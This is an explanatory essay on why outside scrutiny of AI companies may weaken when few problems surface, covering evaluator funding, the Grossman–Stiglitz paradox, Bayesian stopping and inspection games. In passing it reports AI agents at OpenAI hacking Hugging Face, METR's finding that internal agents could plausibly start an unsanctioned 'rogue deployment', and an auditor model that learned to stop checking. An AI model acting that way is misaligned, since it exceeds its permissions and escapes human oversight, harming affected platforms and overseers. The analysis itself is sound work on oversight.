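# Why independent scrutiny of AI companies may weaken when oversight appears to work

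## Who investigates AI companies from outside, and what they gain

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They test their models before release and publish some of the results, often in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities and risks. Outside the companies, nonprofit groups run experiments on the models, government institutes test them, reporters talk to employees, and freelance hackers try to break the products. Independent scrutiny is investigation of an AI company that takes significant time or money and is done by people the company does not employ or direct. Anyone who does this work is an outside investigator.

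Outside scrutiny costs money, and somebody has to pay for it. According to an argument adapted from a 1980 paper on financial markets by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, scrutiny tends to weaken when it seems to be working. If few problems come to light, outsiders have less to gain from looking, so fewer of them look, and a clean record may then reflect fewer searches rather than fewer problems. Whether that happens to AI companies depends a good deal on how outside investigators earn their living, particularly whether anyone pays them for a search that finds nothing.

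### Where a company's own testing ends

An employee who tests a model can often see internal logs and unreleased versions, but the employer pays the salary, sets the task and decides whether to publish the result. An outside investigator gives up most of that access and gains, at least in principle, the freedom to choose a question and publish the answer.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems, examined Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The agreement was unpaid, and METR relied on access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher (METR, 2026). METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's own system card.

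OpenAI made a similar deal after its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices on METR's behalf. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove any non-public information. They report that, apart from the cuts they flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

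Both cases count as independent scrutiny, since METR's people decided what to conclude. But in both, the company controlled what they could see and influenced the wording. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it doesn't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. It named METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.

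### Who pays

METR's funding is the easiest to trace because METR lists its supporters, who include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and several pooled philanthropic funds. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and turns down cash from frontier AI companies and their executives.

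Both groups do accept API credits. Programs send requests to a model through an API, and credits are prepayment for those requests. AVERI takes credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Credits are valuable enough that in March 2026 thieves took a METR access key for public models and used up a substantial amount of them, as METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR*.

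A nonprofit that takes no cash from AI companies can still depend on them for a sizeable running cost if they donate the credits it uses to run their models. An evaluator who needs to run a company's model thousands of times has to get the capacity from that company. Donated credits differ from a salary because evaluators can't pay rent with them, but the company can stop donating them.

AI companies pay contracted red-teamers to attack their systems and find weaknesses. The red-teamers normally receive their fee whether or not they find any. They lack freedom because the client tends to set the target and keep the results. Attacking only what the client chooses barely counts as independent scrutiny, if it counts at all.

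Taxes fund government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that also needs technical evidence. Public money also reaches private evaluators such as METR. The AI Security Institute is among METR's supporters, and the European AI Office has a technical assistance contract with METR that supplies a small part of the group's income.

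Academics live on university salaries and research grants, and they advance their careers by publishing. A good journal or conference is more likely to accept a paper showing that a model deceives its users than one reporting that a search for deception found none. Journalists have even less to gain from finding nothing, because their employers can sell a story about misconduct but usually have nothing to print after three months of inconclusive interviews.

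Many software companies run bounty programs, which pay outside bug hunters for reporting flaws the company did not know about. The second person to report a flaw typically gets nothing, and neither does someone who searches carefully and finds no flaws.

| Outside investigator | Who pays | Main costs | What a finding earns | What finding nothing earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluator | Donors, some governments; companies give credits | Staff, model use, security | Attention, influence, a stronger case to donors; possible strain with the company | The same grant for now, and a publishable result if the search was thorough |
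| Contracted red-teamer | The company examined | Staff time | The fee, perhaps more work | The fee |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Staff, computing | Influence on policy | The same budget until the next review |
| Academic | University and grant-makers | Research time, model use | Publication, reputation | Salary, but often no paper |
| Journalist | News outlet, through readers, advertisers or donors | Reporting time, legal review | A story, readers, reputation | Salary if on staff; little or nothing if freelance |
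| Bug hunter | The company examined, for each valid report | Own time | A bounty | Nothing |

### What an investigation costs

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits. The agents involved in the incident had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI also provided some 1,300 extremely long transcripts. This was too much for three people to read in a week, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", and the cost rose with the amount read. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported the same $400,000 estimate for TIME, as well as the researchers' warning that relying on AI in this way could weaken the investigation.

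The $400,000 in credits comes to about $300 per transcript. This is a rough measure because the credits also paid for experiments and for sorting the messages, and the figure excludes salaries.

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its main workstreams, which covered the capabilities of AI systems, risk assessment and monitoring, could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. The $400,000 in credits for six days' work on one incident was about 8% of that yearly amount for a single workstream.

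Donors have since committed more than the amount requested. METR's *Updates* for August 2026 list commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, a period that began some five months before the Hugging Face incident. How much of the money came after the incident is unclear, so the total is poor evidence that the incident prompted donors to give. But it shows that one evaluator could raise a large amount in advance, without tying each payment to a discovery.

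Some of the expense isn't tied to any particular investigation. An organization that holds companies' secrets becomes a target itself. Two months after the theft of the access key, METR saw attackers systematically probing its public systems and increased its security spending in response. It has to keep paying for security, and for the people who know how to run the tests, even in a year when it finds nothing.

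### What it pays to find nothing

A visible incident is a failure or instance of misconduct that becomes publicly known, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Many problems never become visible incidents, either because nobody finds them or because whoever does keeps quiet, so the number of incidents doesn't show how many problems exist. The base rate is the share of cases in which there is a real problem. The detection rate is the chance that an investigation finds a problem when there is one.

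The chance that an investigation finds a real problem is the share of cases with a hidden problem multiplied by the chance that a search finds it. To use made-up numbers, if one case in ten has a hidden problem and a competent search finds half of those, the chance of a finding is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. It then takes 20 investigations on average to produce one finding. At $400,000 per investigation, each finding costs an average of $8 million.

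This makes payment by results fragile. If a search costs C, the base rate is b and the detection rate is d, someone who earns money only from findings needs a reward of at least C / (b × d) to break even. A bug hunter whose week of work is worth $3,000 needs a bounty of $60,000 in the example above. If the base rate drops from one in ten to one in fifty, the same hunter needs $300,000. The hunter's income also falls if problems are as common as ever but harder to detect. The two situations look the same to the hunter, but only a drop in the number of problems is good news for the public.

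Salaried investigators' pay doesn't depend from week to week on what they find. METR's agreement on Claude Mythos 5.2 included no fee, so METR would earn the same whether the result was worrying or reassuring. The result was partly reassuring, because METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

A good evaluator can benefit even from finding that a risk is limited, whereas a bug hunter earns no bounty for showing that a flaw is absent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, described to donors a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One alarming conclusion was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. A more reassuring one was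 METR's judgment that the agents could not hide such a deployment on a significant scale if the company actively investigated. METR presented this limit on the risk as an achievement of the project, with some justification, because establishing it had required deep access and many tests.

Findings can also hurt an evaluator. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They said this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. An evaluator who works by invitation may therefore be more comfortable with a quiet result, which is nearly the opposite of the bug hunter's position. A finding can leave such an evaluator worse off in the short run, even when it brings attention. In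 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident.

Even the steadier forms of support can end. Donors decide whether to renew grants, legislatures vote on budgets, and companies can let unpaid agreements lapse or stop providing credits. Each will eventually look back over several years and ask what its support achieved. If there were no visible incidents in those years, it is unclear which forms of support would continue.

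## How the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox works

When a stock trader pays for research, other people can use the results without paying, a problem AI evaluators also face. Suppose the trader learns that a company is worth more than its share price and buys shares. This pushes the price up, and anyone watching the price can guess that someone has good news. Using information that others paid to produce is called free-riding. If watching the price were as good as doing the research, nobody would pay for research, so the price would no longer reflect any research.

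Grossman had described this puzzle by 1976, according to *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006). Four years later, Grossman and Stiglitz built a model around it in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. They were arguing against the efficient markets hypothesis, the claim that prices fully reflect all available information. In their model, prices reflect only part of this information, so the people who pay for research keep an advantage just large enough to cover its cost.

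### The asset and the traders

The model has a single period and two assets. The safe asset pays back exactly one dollar for each dollar invested. The risky asset costs P now and pays u at the end of the period, where

u = θ + ε

A trader can pay a cost c to learn θ (theta) in advance, but nobody can learn ε (epsilon) until the period ends. For a drug company, θ might be the trial results that a diligent analyst could piece together, and ε might be next year's surprises. Both are random and follow a bell curve, and knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

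The traders differ only in what they know. Informed traders, who make up a share λ (lambda) of the total, have paid c and seen θ, while uninformed traders see only the price. All dislike risk to the same degree, a. The higher a is, the more expected profit they need to accept the same risk. Their satisfaction with final wealth W follows an exponential formula, −e^(−aW). This simplifies the mathematics because a trader's wealth then doesn't affect how many risky shares they buy.

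An informed trader buys this many shares:

(θ − P) / (a × var(ε))

The numerator is the profit the trader expects on each share. The denominator is the penalty for risk, where var(ε), the variance of ε, measures how widely ε swings. An uninformed trader follows the same rule but has to estimate θ from the price, and uses a larger variance because θ is still uncertain.

The model also requires noise, which is movement in a public signal unrelated to the hidden facts. It comes from the supply of shares per trader, x, which varies at random and cannot be observed by uninformed traders. Balvers (2001), in *Information and Asset Pricing*, suggests a realistic reason for the variation: people sometimes sell because they need cash, whatever the shares are worth. A low price might mean that informed traders have learned something bad, or just that many people needed cash that week.

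### What the price reveals

The price settles where the traders' total demand equals the supply. Grossman and Stiglitz proved that an uninformed trader who sees this price learns exactly as much as from seeing

w = θ − (a × var(ε) / λ) × (x − average x)

This is θ plus an error. The error shrinks when more traders are informed, because their purchases then influence the price more. It also shrinks when traders are less averse to risk or when the research leaves little unknown, because each informed trader then bets more heavily. The error also shrinks when supply varies less.

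Informativeness is how much of what informed people know an onlooker can read from a public signal, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a price, it is the squared correlation between the price and θ. Write m for the variance of the error divided by the variance of θ:

m = (a × var(ε) / λ)² × var(x) / var(θ)

informativeness = 1 / (1 + m)

At an informativeness of 0.75, watching the price removes three quarters of an uninformed trader's uncertainty about θ, measured as variance.

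### How many traders pay

So far λ could be anything. But traders choose whether to pay, and they choose before they see either θ or the price. With exponential satisfaction, the most that a trader would pay to learn θ is

(1 / 2a) × ln( var(u | price) / var(ε) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. The term var(u | price) is the uncertainty about the payoff that remains for someone who knows only the price. Someone who knows θ faces only var(ε). The wider the gap between the two, the more the research is worth.

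Each trader who pays for research makes the price a little more informative, which narrows the gap and makes research less valuable to the next trader. Traders keep paying until that value falls to c. Informed and uninformed traders then do equally well, because the informed traders' extra gains only just cover what they spent. Nobody wants to switch, so this is an equilibrium.

Setting the value of research equal to c and rearranging gives

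var(u | price) = e^(2ac) × var(ε)

Someone who knows only the price is uncertain about ε and about whatever part of θ the price fails to reveal. That makes var(u | price) equal to var(ε) + (1 − informativeness) × var(θ). Putting this into the equation above and writing n for var(θ) / var(ε) gives the model's main result:

informativeness = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

The number n is the ratio of how much traders can learn to how much they can't. The formula holds whenever some traders pay for information and others don't.

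The safe return is missing from the formula only because it equals 1 here. Keiber (2007), in *Reconsidering the impossibility of informationally efficient markets*, found that a higher safe return makes the price less informative, which the original paper missed. This happens because money spent on research could have earned interest, so a higher safe return makes research more expensive.

The amount of noise is also missing, for a more interesting reason that is easiest to see with numbers.

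### A worked example

Let a = 1, c = 0.1 and var(ε) = 1, and let the supply of shares have a standard deviation of 0.2. Since e^(2ac) = e^0.2 is about 1.22, informativeness is roughly 1 − 0.22/n.

When n = 1 and no traders are informed, the price reveals nothing about θ, and learning θ is worth about 0.35, more than three times its cost. That value falls to about 0.20 once 20% of traders have paid to learn θ. If 50% had paid, it would be only 0.06, and some of them would regret paying. The value equals the cost when 37.5% of traders have paid. The other 62.5% pay nothing, but the price still removes 78% of their uncertainty about θ.

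If θ varies less, there is less to find out:

| Amount to learn, n | Informativeness | Share of traders informed | Variance of θ still hidden from the uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 37.5% | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 31.7% | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 21.8% | 0.22 |
| about 0.22 | 0 | 0% | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0.10 |

Traders stop investigating at an n of about 0.22, even though there is still something to learn. At n = 0.1, a trader who paid for research would learn something true and useful, but the research would cost 0.1 and be worth only about 0.05.

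As n falls from 1 to 0.3, informativeness drops by two thirds, but the last column shows that the amount hidden from the uninformed stays at 0.22, as it does in every case where anybody pays for information. The price reveals a smaller share of θ because θ itself varies less.

Traders also know the true value of n. They cut back on research because they correctly judge that there is less to find, not because a run of quiet years has misled them. Using this model to argue that success creates hidden danger therefore requires something more, such as a reason why people would misjudge n.

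The value of n depends on how much θ varies, not on its average. Traders have little reason to investigate a company if everyone already knows whether it is run well or badly.

The cost of research also matters. At n = 1, doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts informativeness from 0.78 to 0.51 and the informed share from 37.5% to about 20%. Nobody pays for research if it costs more than about 0.35, and everybody does if it costs less than about 0.02.

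If n = 1 and c = 0.1 again, but the standard deviation of supply is halved to 0.1, the informed share also halves, to just under 19%, while informativeness stays at 0.78. With less noise, informed traders' bets show up more clearly in the price, so free-riding gets easier and some traders stop paying for information. They keep dropping out until the price is exactly as informative as before, which is why noise doesn't appear in the formula.

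So the number of people investigating is a poor guide to how much they reveal. Better research can make prices more informative while reducing the share of traders who pay for it. Suppose the total variance of the payoff stays at 2, but new methods let a trader who pays discover 90% of it instead of half. Then n rises to 9 and informativeness to 0.98, while the informed share falls to about 19%. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that better research can either raise or lower the informed share. When research is poor, improving it draws more traders in, but when it is already good, the improvement mostly helps the free-riders. In this example, the informed share starts to fall once n passes about 0.74.

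### Why the model needs noise

As supply becomes even steadier, the share of traders who are informed keeps shrinking toward zero, while price informativeness stays at 0.78. If supply doesn't vary at all, there is no equilibrium.

Suppose a few traders pay to learn θ and nothing else moves the price. Everyone else can then work out θ exactly from the price, so paying for it gives no advantage. Each informed trader is too small to affect the price noticeably and expects to trade just as well without paying, so they all stop. Nobody can then learn θ from the price, and the next trader to pay would get something worth 0.35 for 0.1. The value of research is 0 if anybody is informed and 0.35 if nobody is. Because it never equals the cost, at least one trader would do better by switching, whatever share of traders is informed.

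This breakdown happens only if research is worth buying in the first place. If n were 0.1 in the example, a market without noise would have an equilibrium in which nobody bought research or wanted to.

Even with noise, the equilibrium also disappears if research removes all uncertainty (var(ε) = 0). An informed trader would then face no risk and would keep buying or selling until the price revealed θ. When var(ε) is just above zero, an equilibrium exists, with very few informed traders and an almost fully revealing price. *Net trade and market efficiency in Grossman and Stiglitz (1980)* (Ou-Yang and Wu, 2017) showed that a significant amount of trade remains as var(ε) approaches zero, correcting Grossman and Stiglitz's view that trade would vanish.

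Extra public signals can have the same effect as removing noise. If traders can see a futures price (the price agreed today for delivery later) as well as the share price, the uninformed may be able to use the two together to separate θ from the random supply. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that a competitive equilibrium is possible only because trading is costly and the number of markets is limited. Balvers raises a related problem with letting informed traders sell what they know. Passing on a finding costs almost nothing, so competition between sellers would push its price toward zero, and nobody would want to pay for the original research. A single informed seller might end up with a monopoly, but buyers may not believe what that seller tells them.

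The traders who create noise also pay for the research. Dow and Gorton explain that informed traders can recover their costs only if someone else in the market loses money to them. The 1980 model represents these losing traders only as part of the random supply. Later economists proposed candidates, including people who sell after losing a job, investors who follow fads, and fund managers who trade a lot to look as if they know something. Dow and Gorton judged that it was still unclear who these traders are and how they survive their losses. This is a weakness in the model, since all of its research depends on money from people whose behavior it doesn't explain. Unlike these traders, who fund research by accident, METR's donors mean to pay for the outside evaluation of AI companies.

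Economists have modeled several ways that people could keep investigating without noise. The 1980 model assumes that traders understand what prices reveal but ignore their own effect on prices, a combination that the economist Martin Hellwig called "slightly schizophrenic". *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) describes models in which traders are large enough to notice that effect. In one, by Albert Kyle, informed traders trade less and less as noise disappears, so the price never reveals everything they know.

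Vives's own solution drops the assumption that the asset is worth the same to everyone. When banks bid for cash from a central bank, for instance, the cash is worth more to a bank that urgently needs it. Some of what a bank learns from its research is about its own situation, which it can't infer from the market price. So banks still have a reason to pay for research, as long as their valuations are not too closely correlated. Free-riding is therefore worst when everybody wants to know the same fact, as many people do when they ask whether a particular AI system is dangerous.

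Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, traces the breakdown to the exponential formula for satisfaction. His model has several groups of traders, each with its own piece of evidence about whether an asset will pay 1 or 0. With exponential satisfaction and equal risk aversion, the price combines the groups' beliefs the way evidence adds up, so it reveals all the evidence, which it doesn't do with other standard formulas.

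Under logarithmic satisfaction, for example, traders of equal wealth who don't learn from the price produce a price equal to the average of their probabilities. If one trader puts the chance of payment at 99% and another, who has no evidence, puts it at 50%, the price is 0.745. Two traders who each believe 74.5% produce the same price. But if all four started from even odds and their evidence is independent, the evidence supports a 99% chance in the first case and about 90% in the second. Someone who sees only the price can't tell which case it is. Breugem proved that the price reveals only part of the evidence when traders don't learn from the price, and his numerical solutions with three groups show the same when they do. Research therefore keeps some value even without noise.

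The result that the market has no equilibrium depends on special assumptions. The more modest result has held up much better: people who pay for information need some advantage over those who don't, or another source of money.

### What Grossman and Stiglitz did not claim

Grossman and Stiglitz wrote in their 1980 paper that they wanted to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it", although the title suggests a more destructive argument. They ruled out only prices that fully reveal costly information. When research is cheap or very precise, prices in their model still reveal most of what informed traders know.

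Grossman and Stiglitz listed seven conjectures about markets in general and verified them in the exponential example, but said that they had no general proof of any of them. The formula for informativeness comes from that example, so there is no reason to expect an informativeness of exactly 0.78 in a real market, let alone in the scrutiny of AI companies, where there is usually no price to watch.

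The model covers one period, so the rows of the table describe separate markets with different values of n, not one market getting quieter over the years. Balvers lists the lack of dynamics among the model's shortcomings, since in practice research is worth more to whoever finishes it first. Without noise, the model has no equilibrium, but it doesn't show traders endlessly cycling between paying for information and free-riding, because it has no rule for how they move from one step to the next.

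Explaining a decline over time requires another mechanism. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) describe one for news in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*. In their model, society has a stock of truthful information that grows when news producers publish and loses value as the world changes. Producers earn advertising money from visits. If AI systems and digital platforms give readers the news without sending them to the producer, producers earn less and publish less. The stock can then shrink even though the technology for processing information has improved. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet compare this with the 1980 result, and free-riding drives both. But the news producers cut back because they lose revenue, not because they have run out of bad news to report, so the model doesn't show that a quiet period weakens scrutiny.

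Grossman and Stiglitz left for future work the question of whether more research would make society better off, and economists have since given conflicting answers. Balvers argues that traders do too little research because they ignore the benefit to free-riders. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also expect too little information in most cases, but they point out that some spending only buys the chance to know something before everyone else, and there can be too much of this kind of spending.

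Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2025), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, find that traders can rely on their research too little or too much. They ignore that acting on it makes the price more useful to others, which leads them to rely on it too little. They also ignore that errors in it move the price and distort what other people buy, which leads them to rely on it too much. As information gets cheaper, the second effect outweighs the first, and traders eventually buy too much information and trade too heavily on it. *The social value of information uncertainty* (2025) analyzes a similar market in which informed trading makes it harder for investors to share risks but can still leave them better off overall.

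These answers apply only partly to AI companies. Much of what a trader gains from research is another trader's loss, so society may lose little if traders do less research. But an investigator who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system can protect people who have never heard of the investigation, and receives almost none of that benefit as income.

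## The case that scrutiny weakens when few problems show

Suppose an outside investigation of an AI company costs $0.4 million, about as much as Wijk and colleagues used in credits at OpenAI. Suppose also that it always finds a serious problem if there is one, and that a finding is worth $2.5 million to the investigator in grants, later work and reputation. The reward figure is invented, but it helps us compare three reasons why scrutiny might weaken. Investigators may lose most of the value of their findings to free-riders. Problems may become so rare that the expected reward no longer covers the cost of looking for them. And once investigators stop looking, they no longer learn whether that was the right decision.

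### Free-riding on published findings

Say a hidden problem would eventually cost the public $50 million. The investigator who finds it gets $2.5 million, or 5% of the benefit. Once the finding is public, customers can avoid the product, regulators can act, and rival companies can check their own models for the same flaw, all without paying the investigator.

An investigator who received the full $50 million would search whenever the chance of a problem was above 0.4/50, or 0.8%. An investigator who received $2.5 million would search only if the chance was above 0.4/2.5, or 16%. When the chance is between 0.8% and 16%, a search is worth its cost to the public but loses money for the investigator.

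Investigators also free-ride on each other. If the chance of a problem is 20%, a search earns $0.5 million on average, which covers the cost of one search but not two. A second group does better by waiting for the first group's report, so even in a field with ten evaluators, only one might examine each case.

Free-riding alone doesn't explain a decline, since it keeps scrutiny low whether problems are common or rare. But it makes scrutiny more fragile, because if problems slowly became rarer, investigators would give up when the rate fell to 16%, long before the public stopped benefiting from their work.

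### Too few problems to cover the cost

The 16% threshold holds only if the investigator finds every problem. An investigator who finds only half of them needs a base rate above 32% to keep looking, and so gives up sooner as problems become rarer.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies the same difficulty among people who check an AI assistant's work. The assistant makes an error with probability p. A worker who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e), at a personal cost of c(e). If the worker earns a bonus R for every correct answer, checking affects their pay only when the assistant was wrong, so it adds p × q(e) × R to their expected pay.

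In the simple case where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the worker's best choice of effort is p × R, the assistant's error rate times the bonus. Keeping the worker at half effort therefore takes a bonus of 5 when the assistant errs one time in ten, and 50 when it errs one time in a hundred. Yin and colleagues proved that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p. More complex payment rules may slow this growth, but any payment that depends only on accuracy still rises without limit as errors become rarer. They propose planting errors so that checking pays even when real errors are rare.

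The business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had already described a version of this problem, which Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls the human-AI contracting paradox. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related 2020 result by Athey and colleagues, in which workers gather less information when an AI system makes more of the decisions.

A fall in scrutiny can be sensible. If only one case in 200 had a problem, each finding would cost $80 million, more than the $50 million of harm it prevented. Rarity becomes dangerous when problems are still common enough for the public to want a search, or when investigators underestimate how common they are.

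### Clean results that end the search

So far the investigator has known the base rate. In practice investigators have to estimate it, and they learn about it mainly by investigating.

Suppose an investigator starts with a belief that statisticians write as Beta(1, 4). This belief is roughly that of someone who has seen one case with a problem and four without, and its expected base rate of problems is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. An investigation that finds a problem adds one to the first number, and a clean one adds one to the second.

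| Clean investigations so far | Belief | Expected base rate | Expected profit from the next investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 4) | 20% | $100,000 |
| 1 | Beta(1, 5) | 16.7% | $17,000 |
| 2 | Beta(1, 6) | 14.3% | −$43,000 |

A short-sighted investigator, who considers only the next case, stops investigating after two clean results. The investigator still estimates a one in seven chance that the next case has a problem. Because no more results come in, that estimate never changes, whatever the companies do.

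This can easily happen by bad luck. If the true base rate is 30%, two investigations in a row will find no problems 49% of the time. The investigator then stops, although each further investigation would have earned $350,000 on average. Someone who overestimates the base rate keeps investigating and discovers the mistake, while someone who underestimates it stops before discovering it. This explains why people might misjudge how much there is to find, which the 1980 model did not.

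A more patient investigator would continue longer. The third investigation loses $43,000 on average, but it has a one-in-seven chance of finding a problem. Finding one would raise the expected base rate to 25% and make each later investigation worth $225,000. With two more cases to come, the chance of learning this is worth about $64,000, which is more than the expected loss, so the third investigation is worth doing. But rivals can read the finding too. An investigator who expects them to take half of the later cases values that chance at only $32,000 and stops.

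Publishing clean results also spreads their effect to other groups. If all groups start with the same belief and read the same reports, they can all stop investigating after one group reports two clean results. By comparison, an investigator who received the full $50 million for a finding would continue through about 120 clean results.

The example depends heavily on how little the investigator knew at the start. Someone who begins with Beta(10, 40) also expects a base rate of 20%, but bases that estimate on ten times as much experience and would give up only after 13 clean results. Learning should therefore stop most easily in a new field with a short record, a description that fits the study of advanced AI fairly well. But each new model differs from the last, so a sensible investigator wouldn't treat a clean result for one as strong evidence about the next. The example also assumes that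 problems come to light only through investigation.

### When the company reacts

An AI company deciding whether to break a rule may consider the chance of an investigation. An inspection game models this situation, with one side choosing whether to break a rule and the other choosing whether to pay to check.

Keep the same cost and reward for the investigator. Suppose breaking the rule is worth $1 million to the company, and the penalty if the investigator catches it is $5 million. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

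| | Investigator checks | Investigator doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Company breaks the rule | Company −4, investigator 2.1 | Company 1, investigator 0 |
| Company complies | Company 0, investigator −0.4 | Company 0, investigator 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the investigator never checks, the company breaks the rule, which makes checking worthwhile, but once the investigator always checks, the company complies and checking becomes a waste of money. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

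Let v be the chance that the company breaks the rule and k the chance that the investigator checks. The investigator is indifferent when

v × reward − cost = 0, so v = cost / reward = 0.4 / 2.5 = 16%

The company is indifferent when

gain − k × penalty = 0, so k = gain / penalty = 1 / 5 = 20%

In the model, the violation rate doesn't depend on the penalty. Doubling the penalty to $10 million halves the checking rate to 10%, while violations stay at 16%. The share of cases in which a violation comes to light falls from 3.2% to 1.6%, so the tougher penalty would seem to the public to have worked.

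*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this game to AI systems that check one another and uses the established name for the result, the "paradox of penalties". It adds an extra cost, h, for checking someone who did nothing wrong. The violation rate then settles at (cost + h) / (reward + h). In the example, an h of $0.5 million raises the rate from 16% to 30%. For an evaluator who works at a company's invitation, h might be the damage to their relationship with the company.

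The evidence for the paradox is mixed. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues summarize, heavier punishment does reduce checking, but also deters offenders more than the equilibrium predicts. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) offers a possible reason. In its simulations of finite populations, when the penalty is large, chance fluctuations can eliminate all violators, and violations then don't return.

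Agarwal and colleagues also trained two copies of a small language model against each other. A solver either wrote code or declined to answer, and an auditor either wrote a test to expose a bug or declined. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor was declining 99.7% of the time by the middle of training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct code becoming common. But on problems held back from training, the solver still wrote wrong code about 60% of the time at the end, hardly less than at the start. A simpler explanation is that the auditor lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for declining to test faulty code. This is only one run, and it is better evidence that auditors check less when they risk being penalized for mistakes than that they check less when problems become rare.

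In the inspection game's equilibrium, checking never stops completely. This result depends on the investigator knowing how often companies break the rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), for instance, assumes that the inspector can see the crime rate and always checks once it passes a critical level. Outsiders watching AI companies see only the incidents that come to light. In the example, they would see violations in 3.2% of cases when the true rate is 16%, and they would stop checking if they mistook the visible rate for the true one.

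Checking can also collapse if companies can see how hard investigators are trying. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a proposal in which AI companies must buy oversight from private regulators licensed by a government. The nonprofit Fathom has turned a similar idea into model legislation, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. In the paper's model, a regulator chooses whether to pay for good detection tools, and the companies see this choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely.

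Suppose the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies. If good regulation is enough to deter companies, they behave safely whenever they face a good regulator, so a regulator who invests in detection catches nobody and loses the investment. Regulators learn not to invest, and companies return to unsafe development. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* draws on a similar argument from 1980 about law enforcers paid per detection, who foresee that strong deterrence will reduce their income.

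The simulations in Bova and colleagues' paper are less persuasive than its reasoning. They set the cost of good tools at 1, the bounty at 1.2 and the detection rate at 60%. A good regulator then earns 0.72 per unsafe company and loses money even if every company is unsafe, so regulators would give up with or without deterrence. The reasoning holds for a bounty of any size, because the government never has to pay it if deterrence works.

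Bova and colleagues also warn that a reputation for catching companies can work like a bounty if evaluators need it to get future work. Evaluators with fixed grants could face the same problem if donors judge them by the scandals they uncover.

### Fraud and oversight in good times

*Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) presents a fuller model of how people check less when they expect few problems. Investors see each firm's financial report for free and can pay to learn whether the firm is really a good investment. Managers of bad firms can falsify the report, at some cost to themselves. After reading the report, investors skip the check if it costs more than the chance that the firm is bad times the loss from funding a bad firm.

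Reusing the earlier numbers, let a check cost $0.4 million and a bad firm lose investors $2.5 million. A good firm earns them at least $0.5 million. Good firms produce a strong report 80% of the time, and bad firms do so 30% of the time if they are honest and 70% if they cheat. The model then produces five situations, depending on how many firms investors believe are bad before they read any reports:

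| Share of firms believed to be bad | Whom investors check | Bad firms that commit fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Above 34% | Every firm they fund | None |
| 18% to 34% | Some firms with strong reports, and any they fund with weak ones | More as optimism grows, from none to all |
| 11% to 18% | Only firms with weak reports, if they fund them at all | All |
| 5% to 11% | Some firms with weak reports | Fewer as optimism grows, from all to none |
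| Below 5% | Nobody | None |

Fraud is most common when investors are fairly optimistic. If they are very pessimistic, a false report doesn't help a firm because they check every firm they fund. If they are extremely optimistic, a bad firm can raise money with a weak report, so it has no need to cheat.

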